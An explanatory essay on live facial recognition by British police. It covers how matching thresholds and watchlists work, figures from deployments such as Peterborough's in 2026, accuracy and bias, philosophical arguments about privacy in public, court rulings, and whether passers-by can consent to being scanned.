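# Privacy risks of AI face recognition in public spaces: consent, reuse of images and telling the public

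## How a camera in a street recognises a face

Facial recognition software compares faces in images, usually to find out whether two pictures show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, and border agencies use it to check travellers at passport gates. Police forces also use live facial recognition, in which cameras film people as they walk down a street and software immediately compares each face with a list of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried this at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it in ordinary operations since 2020, according to the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

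The British Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) reported that two in three people supported police use of face recognition, and that many also worried about misuse and false identification. Privacy objections start with the fact that the cameras scan everyone who passes, though police don't suspect most of them of anything. Nobody asks these people first, and some never learn that they were scanned. Another fear is that images taken for one purpose will be used for another. How serious these concerns are depends partly on what the equipment does with a face and how long it keeps the result.

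### From video to alert

Before the cameras go up, officers assemble a watchlist of photographs, mostly taken in custody, of the people they are looking for. Neighbourhood Alert's *Live facial recognition set for first use in Cambs*, a message from Cambridgeshire Police to residents in May 2026, gives the categories as suspects wanted for offences, people with outstanding arrest warrants, and high-risk offenders under notification requirements. Hills explains in *Equality Impact Assessment* that, in the same force, an officer of at least superintendent rank must authorise each deployment.

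The cameras then cover a defined area, which Kent Police call the "Zone of Recognition". Software finds the faces in each frame of video and draws a box around each one. Fog on a lens or a system fault can disrupt this step. An operator for Hertfordshire Police noted that the cameras were "Boxing faces well" with "no fog on either lens", but then lost most of an hour to a system fault.

From each boxed face the software computes a biometric template, a list of numbers that stands in for the face. Police notices tend to describe it as a set of measurements, such as the distance between the eyes and the nose. That fits early systems better than current ones. Today a neural network (software that engineers tune on very large numbers of example photographs) typically produces a few hundred numbers, and most of them have no plain meaning taken singly. What matters is that two photographs of one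 person give similar lists, and photographs of two people give dissimilar ones. A common way to compare templates $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which comes close to 1 when the lists nearly agree. Commercial products convert this sort of result into a score of their own. In the software that the Japanese firm NEC supplies to the Met, the scale runs from zero to one, as Computer Weekly explained in its account of the system's testing.

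The software repeats the comparison for every photograph on the watchlist. If a score reaches a threshold that the police have set in advance, officers get an alert showing the two pictures side by side, and an officer decides whether to approach the person. An alert only suggests that the two faces are alike, and it often doesn't lead to an arrest. In one deployment that Essex Police recorded, eleven alerts, all correct, led to nine interventions and no arrests. Some people are on a watchlist only so that officers can check that they are keeping to court conditions.

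If there is no alert, the system automatically deletes the face and its template. Cambridgeshire Police delete images linked to an alert immediately after use or within 24 hours, according to McMillan (2026) in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*, an article in a Cambridge newsletter. By contrast, the watchlist photographs come from police records that exist before and after the operation.

### What the threshold does

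Suppose a wanted man walks past in good light and scores 0.81 against his custody photograph. A wanted woman in a hat, whose photograph is eight years old, scores 0.61. A stranger who happens to look like someone on the list scores 0.63. With the threshold at 0.60, all three set off alerts and officers may stop an innocent person. At 0.64, neither the stranger nor the wanted woman sets off an alert. No threshold catches both wanted people without also flagging the stranger, because the stranger scores higher than the wanted woman.

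The same trade-off applies to a real crowd, with thousands of scores. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed matches, and lowering it does the opposite. The two settings in the example are realistic. Testers recommended 0.6 for NEC's software in 2023, and *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, an official table of police operations at the port of Holyhead, lists 0.64. But a score is meaningful only for the software that produced it. Essex Police said they would set their threshold "at 0.6 or above". The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that this figure came from tests of NEC's product, which Essex does not use (Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* describes the dispute).

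A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. If a stranger has a tiny probability $p$ of wrongly matching any one photograph, the probability of wrongly matching at least one of $W$ photographs is $1-(1-p)^W$, or roughly $Wp$. Doubling the list at the same threshold therefore roughly doubles the number of false alerts.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate, meaning the proportion of people in the crowd who are wanted. Take a system that produces ten false alerts per million faces and catches nine wanted people in ten. If 200 wanted people are among the million, officers get 180 correct alerts and ten false ones, so about 95 per cent of alerts are right. If only two wanted people pass the same system, officers get about two correct alerts and ten false ones, and most of the people they stop are innocent. A trial on London's railways, where police spent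 £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, resembled the second case more closely. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

### Other searches, and what happens to CCTV

British police use the same matching technique in two other ways. In retrospective facial recognition, investigators take a still from CCTV or a phone after a crime and search for it among custody photographs. Forces have had a national tool for this since 2014, and the Home Office says they run more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs one person with a phone app and searches the custody database on the spot. Only two forces had the app in December 2025. Kent Police call this method "fundamentally different" from live scanning because a person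 chooses which face to check.

All of these are identification, in which the software compares one unknown face with many known ones to find out whose it is. Verification compares one face with one claimed identity, as a passport gate does. The officer's phone app searches a whole database, so it is identification, though it can look like verification because the person is standing there and may have given a name.

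Ordinary CCTV has filmed strangers for decades, but it doesn't link their pictures to names. To identify someone in a recording, an officer has to show the still to people until somebody recognises it, and to trace one person across a town, someone has to sit through the footage. Software that computes templates from recordings turns both jobs into searches. It can find the name that goes with a face, provided a named photograph exists in some database, and it can use a named photograph to find every stored recording in which that face appears, with times and places. These searches depend on how long images are kept. A live police system that discards unmatched faces at once leaves no record of them to search, whereas footage kept for a month can be searched for purposes nobody had in mind when the camera filmed it. A camera with face recognition need not look any different from one without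 it. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) explains that many councils now buy "AI CCTV" cameras in which face recognition is one of several functions the operator can switch on.

### Who runs the cameras in 2026

Police forces are the best documented operators of live face recognition. The Home Office counted ten forces in England and Wales that had used it by December 2025, and McMillan cites a *Guardian* count of thirteen by May 2026. The South East Londoner reports that the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, about one per 3,500 faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports that Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces over 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one per nearly 19,000 faces. Most deployments use vans, though the Met has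 piloted fixed cameras in Croydon.

Besides the police, at least two English councils, Preston and North Tyneside, each run more than 100 face-recognition cameras. Shops use the technology to spot known or suspected thieves, and nightclubs use it to spot barred patrons. Private individuals can do something similar without a camera network by uploading a stranger's photograph to a face search engine.

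### Two operations in Peterborough

Cambridgeshire Police first used live face recognition on 16 May 2026, in the centre of Peterborough, and used it there again in June, for six hours each time. McMillan gives the fullest figures, with 56,534 faces scanned in total, watchlists of 579 and 577 people, ten alerts, nine of them confirmed as matches, and four arrests or other disposals. Other accounts from police and local reporters are consistent with these figures. *Facial recognition sting scans 34,000 faces in six hours* (Elworthy, 2026) covers the May operation, and *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) gives the rounded total. *Facial Recognition Cameras Return to Peterborough City Centre* (Dublin, 2026) reports an inspector's count of seven positive identifications and two arrests in May, both for failing to appear in court over thefts.

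The system scanned 56,534 faces and raised ten alerts, so 99.98 per cent of scans produced no alert. That is one alert for about every 5,650 faces and one arrest or other disposal for about every 14,000. These are counts of faces, not people, so a shopper who crosses the square twice may well be counted twice. The software checked each face against nearly 580 photographs, making some 33 million comparisons in total.

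The tenth alert may not have been an error, as McMillan also reports that police recorded no *confirmed* false alerts. On Hertfordshire Police's forms, "unconfirmed" means that officers never engaged with the person, and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has a separate column for true alerts that stayed unconfirmed. If Cambridgeshire counts in the same way, the tenth face could have belonged to a wanted person who disappeared into the crowd, or to somebody who only looked like one.

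If the tenth alert was an error, the false alert rate was one in 56,534, or about 18 per million faces. But if errors arrive independently, a single observed error is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5 and 99 per million. If the tenth alert was correct, the observed rate is zero, but the data still can't rule out a true rate of 50 per million. Larger operations suggest a rate near the low end of these figures. Bedfordshire Police recorded no false alerts in 788,000 scans, according to *Effective, intelligence-led use of technology to target crime* (2026), a case study by NEC, which sells the software. The Met had ten in more than three million, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

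| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Per million faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterborough, May and June 2026 | 56,534 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 18 |
| Bedfordshire, September 2025 to May 2026 | over 788,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 3 |
| London rail trial | over 500,000 | 1 | about 2 |

Manchester's watchlists hold about 9,000 people, so Peterborough's rate of 18 false alerts per million faces would rise to about 275 per million there if the threshold were the same. Five Manchester operations between 19 December 2025 and 14 January 2026 scanned about 85,800 faces in total, which should have produced about two dozen false alerts. Greater Manchester Police recorded 42 alerts, none of them false. Either Manchester sets a stricter threshold or, more probably, the Peterborough figure is much too high.

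Such records don't include the people the software missed, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. The Home Office cites tests in which the software had an 89 per cent chance of picking out someone on the watchlist. If it performed as well on the day, nine correct alerts suggest that about ten wanted people passed the cameras and the software missed one.

### Accuracy, and whom the errors fall on

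The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, runs the official tests. Its 2023 evaluation for the Met and South Wales Police found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups when NEC's live software ran at a threshold of 0.6. At low thresholds it did find a bias against Black people, its scientist Tony Mansfield told MPs (Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*). Cambridgeshire's equality assessment states that the software "does not display any bias", without mentioning that this depends on the threshold. NPL used the same method and dataset for its 2026 tests of Corsight's Apollo 4, a rival product that Essex uses. Summarising that work and a second study, Essex Police (2026) report no evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people, but both studies found disparities in how well it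 recognises people who are on the list. The findings on retrospective searches were worse. After NPL's October 2025 report on the software behind the Police National Database, the ICO, the data protection regulator, disclosed in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of "historical bias" in the algorithm only the week before. That version dates from 2020, and its maker has updated the software several times since (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

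Results from the street are harder to interpret. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, and the force told BBC News that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. If 40 per cent of the faces scanned had belonged to Black people, and everyone scanned was equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about once in 80 tries. At 50 per cent, it would happen about once in 18. The imbalance would therefore be unsurprising only if the crowd had a very high proportion of Black people or the watchlist included many Black faces, since a false alert occurs when someone resembles a person on the list. If the watchlist were the cause, the software would not be at fault, but that would be little comfort to the people officers stopped.

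Better software and stricter thresholds do reduce wrongful stops, and on the Met's figures these are already rare beside the 962 arrests that the force credits to live recognition in the same year (Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025)). Greater accuracy does not address the objection to scanning everyone. In Peterborough, a system with no false alerts and no missed ones would still have computed a template from all 56,534 faces to find about ten. Police answer that they delete the data from unmatched faces almost at once. Big Brother Watch, which opposes all live recognition, objects to the check itself, however briefly the data is kept and however rarely the software is wrong.

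## Whether people have a claim to privacy in public places

Big Brother Watch's objection to the check itself assumes that people in a street have some privacy to lose. Many philosophers and judges have doubted that they do. Their reasoning fits in three lines:

1. What a person lets anyone see is not private.
2. A camera in a street sees only what anyone standing there could see.
3. So filming or scanning a street takes nothing private from the people in it.

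Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, uses a red sweater to illustrate the argument against a claim to privacy in public, though she goes on to reject it. On this argument, someone who strolls downtown in a red sweater has shown everybody what they were wearing and when. They can't reasonably ask others to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it, and a rule requiring this would seriously restrict everyone else. Nissenbaum calls this the "knock-down" argument because judges, companies and writers friendly to privacy had treated it as decisive. Jeffrey Reiman, one of those writers, thought that people need privacy to form a sense of self, but he still granted that nobody has a right to go unseen on a crowded street.

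### Three sceptics

The sceptics reach this conclusion by different routes. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, argued in 1975 that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, mainly rights over property and over one's own person. She claimed that the notion of privacy explains nothing that those rights don't already explain, though, as Kaplan (2023) points out in *To be a face in the crowd*, she didn't think privacy unimportant. On this view, a pedestrian who complains about a camera has to say what property it damaged or what right over the body it infringed, which is hard to do. Thomson was willing to say that people have a right not to be looked at, but she thought they waive it by going about uncovered.

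Lever (2012), in *Privacy, Private Property and Collective Property*, argues that collective ownership sometimes promotes privacy, so claims to privacy can't all be claims to own something. A park bench, for example, belongs to everybody, but it may be the only place where two people who live in crowded flats can talk alone.

Mark Alfino and Randolph Mayes (2003) doubt that discreet observation wrongs someone who is unaware of it, or that mining personal information wrongs anyone if nobody misuses the results.

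Jesper Ryberg, a Danish philosopher, gave the sceptics their best-known example in 2007. Mrs Aremac is an old woman who can no longer go outside, so she sits at a third-floor window and watches the street. She does nothing wrong, and Ryberg asks why a camera at the same window should be any worse. He argues that her eyes can also zoom and follow people, and that people in the street may not know about her either. The camera's operators are looking for criminals, but so is a police officer on the beat, whom few people accuse of violating rights. Ryberg accepts that people have some legitimate interest in privacy in public. He thinks CCTV wrongs them through misuse of what it collects, not through the collection itself, as when operators go beyond crime prevention and sell what they see to employers.

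Ryberg was writing about ordinary CCTV, and his second premise is harder to defend once software compares faces. To do what the cameras did in Peterborough, Mrs Aremac would have to check about 1.3 faces a second against nearly 580 police photographs for twelve hours. Nobody standing in the square could have obtained the information the system produced. A sceptic can reply that each comparison would be innocent if a person made it, and that doing an innocent thing quickly doesn't make it wrong. Much of the dispute is over whether that reply is right.

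### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum rejects the first premise. She argues that people give out information in particular settings, and each setting has norms about what may be shared and with whom. Patients tell doctors about their bodies and borrowers tell banks about their money without feeling exposed. Yet people are annoyed when a shop assistant insists on a name and address for a cash sale, though neither fact is intimate. Nissenbaum calls it "contextual integrity" when information is shared according to the norms of the setting where people gave it. In her view, breaking those norms violates privacy, whether or not the information was ever secret.

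Zimmer (2005) describes two kinds of norm in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may properly reveal or ask in a setting, and norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards. Shoppers expect others in the queue to see what is in their trolleys, but they haven't agreed that the shop may sell the list to a firm that builds profiles of them. For Nissenbaum, the knock-down argument that people have consented to "it" shifts between two meanings of "it", being seen and having the information passed on. She compares a face or a shopping trolley with a published book, which anyone may read although the author keeps control over copying.

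Nissenbaum also thinks that the quantity of information matters. She quotes a detective novel in which a murder suspect was jogging in Central Park at the time of the crime. Hundreds of people saw him, but he has no alibi because none of them noticed him. People in the street used to have this kind of protection without any help from the law, since observers forget and rarely compare notes. Nissenbaum borrows a thought experiment from the computer scientist Larry Hunter, in which neighbours write down everything they see from their windows and then pool their notes. None of them has looked at anything hidden, yet together they hold a detailed profile of everyone in the street. Face recognition run over stored footage could compile similar profiles without anyone keeping watch. The police could use it to confirm the jogger's alibi, but they would also learn where everyone else in the park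 had been.

The difficulty for the theory is that norms change. Nissenbaum concedes that if norms are mere convention, people will get used to surveillance and stop objecting. She therefore argues that some norms must protect something valuable in its own right, such as the ability to be a different person to an employer, a friend and a parent. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) concluded from this that public surveillance violates a right to privacy and amounts to "injustice and even tyranny". Nissenbaum (2007) presents contextual integrity more modestly, as a framework for judging flows of information and explaining why some cause an outcry.

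Contextual integrity is easier to apply to supermarket data than to a police watchlist. Police have long looked for wanted people in the street, often with photographs in hand, so a defender of live recognition can say that it follows an old norm with a better tool. An opponent can reply that the old norm was to look for a particular suspect where police had reason to expect one, and to leave everyone else alone. The framework clarifies this disagreement, but choosing between the two descriptions of the norm takes further argument.

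### Privacy in a crowd

Véliz (2018), in *In the Privacy of Our Streets*, also rejects the first premise, but starts from the observation that people often have more privacy in a busy square than at home, where children ask questions and relatives judge. A dissident who thinks her house is under surveillance may be able to meet a fellow activist only in public, and a couple without money for a room may have nowhere else to kiss. Véliz also imagines a man hit by a car, whose clothes the paramedics cut away to treat him. Everyone on the pavement can see him, but that doesn't mean they may photograph him and publish the picture. A person in full view can therefore still have a claim on how others behave.

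Véliz distinguishes being accessible from being accessed. Anyone in a street is accessible to strangers, because streets have to be open to all. Strangers make this bearable through what the sociologist Erving Goffman called civil inattention, the custom of glancing at passers-by just long enough to acknowledge them and then looking away. The custom depends on restraint, since anyone could stare but hardly anyone does. A camera that measures every face works without this restraint, and passers-by can't see when it stops watching them, as they can with a person.

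A sceptic may say that staring is bad manners and that manners don't create rights. Véliz agrees that the law should leave stares alone, because enforcing a ban would require a police state. She wants legal limits on what she calls avoidable invasions, meaning those that aren't necessary for people to use the street. She criticises businesses most. Her examples include shops that identify customers by their faces, and CCTV operators who keep footage too long or track people without reasonable suspicion.

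Lever (2007), replying to Ryberg in *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, accepts that Mrs Aremac does nothing wrong but denies that much follows from this about governments. Whether an act invades privacy can depend on who authorised it as well as on what the observer sees. A guest may read a diary if its owner offers it, but violates the owner's privacy by reading the same page uninvited. In Lever's view, a government that posts a sentry at the end of a street has to justify itself in a way that a resident at her window does not, because it has powers over the people it watches. She adds that Mrs Aremac daydreams while a camera watches constantly, so the camera is more like a prying neighbour who spends less time at the window than Mrs Aremac but takes in more.

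Lever also worries about the attitude behind universal checking. She finds it degrading for the state to treat everyone as a potential criminal, without evidence or any way to rebut the suspicion, even if nobody is arrested. She isn't certain that CCTV does this, and she doesn't conclude that it violates rights. She says that deciding this would require knowing whether the cameras prevent more serious harm, and whether their operators could reduce the threat to privacy without losing the benefit.

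### Obscurity and the risk of collection

Kaplan thinks that part of what people could lose in the street is better called obscurity than privacy. A person has obscurity when others can see where she is and what she does but can't connect it to her identity. A traveller who tells a stranger on a train about her beliefs and her reasons for the journey gives up some privacy, but she remains anonymous as long as the stranger doesn't know her name. Kaplan's account is therefore an objection to the second premise. Anyone in the street can see a person's face, but only people who already know her can tell whose it is. Face recognition lets strangers identify her too.

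He then takes on the claim that only misuse is wrong. Collecting named records exposes people to harm even if nobody has misused the records yet, and imposing a risk on people can itself be unjust. By risk he means the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude. Imposing one is just only if it meets three conditions:

- The practice serves a purpose that could justify some risk.
- The risk is necessary, so that no less risky means would achieve the same purpose.
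- The risk is proportionate to the benefit.

Kaplan worries that profiles built from months of a person's movements, purchases, companions and facial expressions would show what frightens or tempts them, which would help anyone who wanted to manipulate them. Employers, insurers and landlords might buy the profiles and quietly turn people away. Kaplan accepts that finding missing people and suspects is a legitimate purpose, but argues that it doesn't require tracking everyone by name. An operator could keep location data separate from names until a court issued a warrant, and could ban any analysis of behaviour that is tied to an identity. If governments are unlikely to keep to such limits, he thinks it prudent to ban them from combining face recognition with video surveillance at all.

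Kaplan describes a network that follows everybody, and he assumes that recognition is reliable only if most citizens are in the database. The British operations don't support that assumption. Peterborough's short watchlists produced at most one false alert, and longer lists tend to produce more. A watchlist system also doesn't name the people it fails to match, so they remain almost as obscure as they were before the scan. For such a system, his three conditions mostly concern the possibility that the operator will later lengthen the list or start keeping the data.

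### People who want to be seen

Most of these replies are hard to apply to protest, because protesters go out to attract attention. Stahl (2020), in *Privacy in Public*, distinguishes accidentally public activities, such as travelling to work, from intentionally public ones, such as giving a speech at a rally. Arguments about intimacy or the freedom to be left alone support the commuter's claim to privacy fairly well, but the speaker seems to have given up both.

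Stahl argues that surveillance damages the debate itself. He imagines a speaker who makes a moral case against a government's environmental policy while plainclothes officers record who is present and what they say. She wants listeners to weigh her argument, but the officers treat it as evidence of what she believes and may do next. Once she knows this, she has a reason to choose her words partly for the officers, and her audience, realizing this, has a reason to wonder whether she means what she says. If enough people reason like this, speeches stop working as arguments, and democratic decisions lose some of the open discussion that makes them legitimate. The more familiar worry is that surveillance frightens people away from protests, but the harm Stahl describes would occur even if everybody still came.

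He limits his argument to systematic surveillance with long retention. Occasional monitoring, or information gathered only for short-term use, may not do this kind of damage, so a police van that deletes unmatched faces at once would seem to fall outside the argument. However, the harm he describes depends on what speakers and listeners have reason to believe. People at a rally can't inspect the software, so deletion protects the debate only as far as they trust the police to do it.

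Kaplan objects to live scanning of political and religious gatherings for a different reason. Listing the people at a rally is not an open threat, but it lets them know that consequences are possible. He thinks a state with so much power over its citizens has a duty to reassure them that they can assemble safely. If some of the crowd commit crimes, police can get a warrant afterwards and identify those people from recordings. This would work for rioters, but not for the case police usually give to justify live scanning, in which a person already wanted for something else walks past.

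### A friend, a detective and an official with a perfect memory

A woman leaves a clinic and a friend across the road recognises her. The friend can now connect her name with a place and a time, which is as much as any software could have supplied, but hardly anyone would say the friend has wronged her. Kaplan treats the right to obscurity as conditional because nobody can expect acquaintances not to notice them. Véliz regards being recognised in this way as unavoidable exposure, which calls for tact. She describes meeting a colleague who blushes, lets go of someone's hand and turns to a shop window. The decent response is to walk on and say nothing. On Nissenbaum's account, the problem would arise if the friend told the woman's employer. An objection to face recognition therefore can't rest only on the fact that it recognises people.

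Suppose instead that a detective follows the same woman for a month, always from the public pavement, and writes down each address she visits. Anyone could have seen what he saw, so on the sceptical argument she has lost nothing private. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reach a similar conclusion. They argue that an act that doesn't violate the right to privacy can't start to violate it by going on longer, so the right doesn't protect people against gawking or stalking. *Why Extending Actions through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy* defends the opposite view, claiming that their argument fails on their own definition of the right and that they overlook the harm gawking and stalking do to privacy.

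Ryberg places the wrong in what happens to the detective's notes. But if the client burned them unread and the woman found out a year later, she would surely still think that something had been done to her. Ryberg could reply that she is upset at having been singled out, which is a complaint about harassment and not about privacy. But that reply puts the wrong back in the watching, where his opponents say it was.

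The third case is an official who stands in the square every day and remembers everyone who crosses it. He follows nobody in particular and has never told anyone what he saw. On the misuse view, he is harmless so far. Lever would say that the government needs a justification for posting him there. Hunter thought that a complete record would change how people act in public even if nobody ever used it. For Kaplan, much depends on whether the official can name the people he remembers. A man whom he remembers only as tall and walking a dog at ten past eight keeps most of his obscurity. But if the official can name the man on request, everyone who uses the square depends on his discretion and that of his superiors.

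This case is the hardest for the sceptics, because people in the square cannot check what the official remembers or whom he tells, and by the time they learn of a misuse it is too late to withhold the information. Retrospective search is similar, since the CCTV system keeps the footage and the software can supply the name months later. Live recognition, as British police describe it, differs because it scans everyone but keeps data only on people on the list.

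### Faces that the system deletes at once

Defenders of live recognition rely heavily on that forgetting. Their argument also has premises that one can take separately:

1. A check affects someone's privacy only if somebody learns or keeps something about them.
2. When a face matches nobody on the watchlist, no officer learns whose it is, and the system deletes the template at once.
3. So the check leaves the privacy of unmatched people as it was.

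Véliz offers unexpected support for the first premise. She holds that someone who finds a diary and doesn't read it has taken no privacy from its owner, because nobody has gained access to the contents. A face template that exists briefly inside a computer, and that no person ever consults, seems rather like the unread diary.

Suppose a guard at the entrance to the square asks every passer-by for an identity card, checks the name against a list, hands the card back and forgets the name. He keeps no record, yet most people in a country without routine identity checks would object to him. They would object partly to the delay and to having to obey him, but a camera involves neither. A closer comparison is a guard who reads the cards from a distance through a telescope, without stopping anyone. He still learns each name for a second, which software arguably never does, so a closer comparison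 still is a machine that reads a chip in each card and raises an alarm only for names on the list.

Some people will feel that the objection no longer applies at this point. Others will say that its most important part remains, because the state checks everyone who enters the square without any reason to suspect them, and the result determines whether officers will stop them. Those who hold the second view must reject the first premise, because they think a check does something to a person even if it leaves no trace. Defenders can point out that a police officer who studies the faces in a crowd also, in a sense, checks everyone. But the officer can look for only a few suspects at a time and has to choose which ones.

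The second premise depends on how the operator has set up the system, and the operator can change that. Someone could order the guard to start remembering tomorrow, and people on the pavement would see no difference in him.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has taken both sides of this argument in cases about cameras that read car number plates and compare them with police lists. In 2008 it struck down laws in two states, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, that allowed such checks. But it also held that the police did not interfere with a driver's right to control personal data if they compared the plate at once, found no match and deleted it immediately without trace. In German law, an interference is any act that restricts a basic right and so needs a legal basis and a sufficient reason. Under the 2008 ruling, drivers whose plates were deleted in this way therefore had no grounds for complaint.

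The court gave up that position in December 2018, when it ruled on the laws of Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse. It held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the camera reads, including those who produce no hit and drive on without noticing. The court reasoned that police check innocent drivers' plates deliberately, because they can find the wanted car only by checking all the others. By contrast, there is no interference if equipment picks up data by accident and discards it because the authorities have no interest in it. The court added that in a free society people should be able to move about without the state registering them at will, and without having to account for their honesty.

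Under the ruling, police may still carry out the checks for sufficiently weighty purposes and with a proper reason, but the court found parts of all three laws unconstitutional because they didn't meet these conditions. English judges also held in the Bridges case that a live scan engages the right to private life even when the police delete the data almost instantly. Australia's privacy regulator has treated images held for milliseconds as collected.

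The court's reasoning about number plates rested on the fact that the police deliberately check everyone, which live face recognition also does. The reasoning doesn't depend on how plates differ from faces. One could argue that faces need more protection, because a plate exists so that the state can identify the car, and a driver can leave the car at home. One could also argue that they need less, because a plate leads through the vehicle register to a keeper's name, whereas the template of an unmatched face does not lead the operator to anyone.

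### Small intrusions and reasonable expectations

American courts ask what privacy a person can reasonably expect. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a phone booth, and the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, "protects people, not places". Courts have since used the test in Justice Harlan's separate opinion, which requires that a person actually expects privacy and that society is prepared to accept the expectation as reasonable. The majority also said that the amendment does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public, which is close to the sceptics' first premise. Nissenbaum traces that idea through later cases in which the Court let police search rubbish left out for collection and look into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet. The Court limited the idea in *Carpenter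 v. United States* (2018), after the FBI had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. It decided by five votes to four that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in such a record of their movements, so police generally need a warrant. The majority added that it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. A pedestrian could cite *Carpenter* against a camera network that reconstructs months of her movements, but it would help her much less against a van that checks her face once.

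A test based on expectations is weak because expectations change. In the helicopter case, Justice O'Connor reasoned from how regularly the public flies at that height, so people can expect less privacy from above as flights become more common. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), an American law review article, argues that privacy rules rely on social norms to decide which intrusions are serious enough to count, but people get used to being watched. The law helps them get used to it by ignoring the smallest intrusions, such as a doorbell camera or a pair of glasses that records. The article calls these small losses of privacy "nicks", after death by a thousand cuts. Véliz similarly compares them to litter, since one dropped wrapper does no visible damage, and by the time the damage is visible it may be past repair.

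Live recognition fits the description well, since each scan takes a fraction of a second and most people never notice it. But a commuter who walked past a working fixed camera twice every working day would be checked about 450 times a year. If the system really deletes unmatched faces, no data builds up from those checks, but people may get used to being checked. The argument in *Privacy Nicks* therefore depends on a psychological claim, that people who accept face recognition vans will more readily accept whatever comes next. That claim has to be true of cameras that keep nothing as well as those that keep everything.

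The usual reply is that benefits can outweigh a tiny intrusion. If a scan barely harms a passer-by, the thousands of scans behind each arrest may be justified when they find a violent man. They are harder to justify when they find someone who missed a court date over a theft, as in Peterborough's two arrests in May. A force that cites a year's arrests should also weigh them against a year's scans, not against the trivial harm of one. Even then, measuring the harm of each scan would miss a loss that comes from scanning becoming a habit.

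Anyone who replies that the arrests outweigh the loss of privacy has given up the sceptics' position, because Thomson and Ryberg argued that a passer-by loses no privacy.

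## Whether passers-by can consent to being scanned

A passer-by who agreed to be scanned may have no complaint, even if the scan takes some of her privacy. Patients let doctors examine them and passengers let airport staff open their bags, and few people would say that the doctor or guard wrongs someone who agreed. Some defenders of live face recognition apply the same reasoning to passers-by, arguing that the police put up signs and that anyone who dislikes the cameras can take another street.

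### What valid consent requires

The fullest legal definition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which Britain largely kept after it left the Union. Consent counts under the GDPR only if it meets these conditions:

- It is free, so the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it.
- It is specific to a stated purpose and doesn't stretch to others.
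- It is informed, which means the person knew beforehand who wanted the data and why.
- It is unambiguous. The person has to say or do something that clearly signifies agreement, and silence is not enough.
- The person can withdraw it as easily as she gave it.

An organisation that relies on consent must also be able to prove that it obtained it. For biometric data that identifies people, the GDPR requires explicit consent unless one of a few other exceptions applies. Placing a finger on a fingerprint reader may be unambiguous consent, but explicit consent requires an express statement, such as a signature under a sentence that names the use. Australia has similar conditions for valid consent. The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide from the national privacy regulator, adds that the person must have the capacity to understand the question and communicate an answer.

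These conditions are hard to meet with cameras. Fox Rothschild's *Conducting Video Surveillance* (2019), an American law firm's note on draft European guidelines, reports that consent can justify video surveillance only in exceptional cases. A later summary by the EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection regulators that wrote the guidelines, states that face recognition on video needs a stronger justification, often explicit consent. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices*, a business that installs biometric cameras for its own purposes will usually need explicit consent from everyone. A business can hardly ever get this from a whole crowd, so in practice the requirement bans most commercial scanning of open places.

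The police differ because the law lets them scan people on grounds other than consent, and British forces rely on those grounds. But the Met has also told people that they may decline a scan, so it matters whether they can in practice.

### A sign on the way to work

Some public bodies have tried to get consent from a sign alone. In 2019 an American appeals court held that it counts as a search under the US Constitution when parking officers chalk a car's tyre. *If You're Reading This, It's Too Late* (Tomkovicz, 2020) describes how the town of Bristol, Tennessee, then put up signs reading "By parking in timed spaces, you consent to your tires being chalked". If such signs were enough, a government could get round any limit on searches by announcing them in advance. Denver's police had 256 street cameras, which the state's investigation bureau planned to connect to face recognition software.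 The signs there mentioned only video cameras, so people who read them would not have known that software might measure their faces.

Suppose a hospital cleaner walks to work over a footbridge, the only way across a railway line, and the police park a van at the far end beside a sign announcing live facial recognition. She can avoid the camera only by missing her shift, so her consent is hardly free. Drivers put up with road closures they never agreed to, which supports the claim that the state may impose some things without consent, but it doesn't show that the cleaner consented to being scanned.

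Walking past isn't specific consent either, because the same steps take her past the council's CCTV and the police van, and she can't accept one and refuse the other. If the police doubled the watchlist overnight, or began to look for witnesses as well as suspects, crossing the same bridge would be treated as consent to that too. To give informed consent, she would need to know which force is scanning, what for, what it keeps and how to object, but she has only a few seconds to learn this from a sign, if she notices it.

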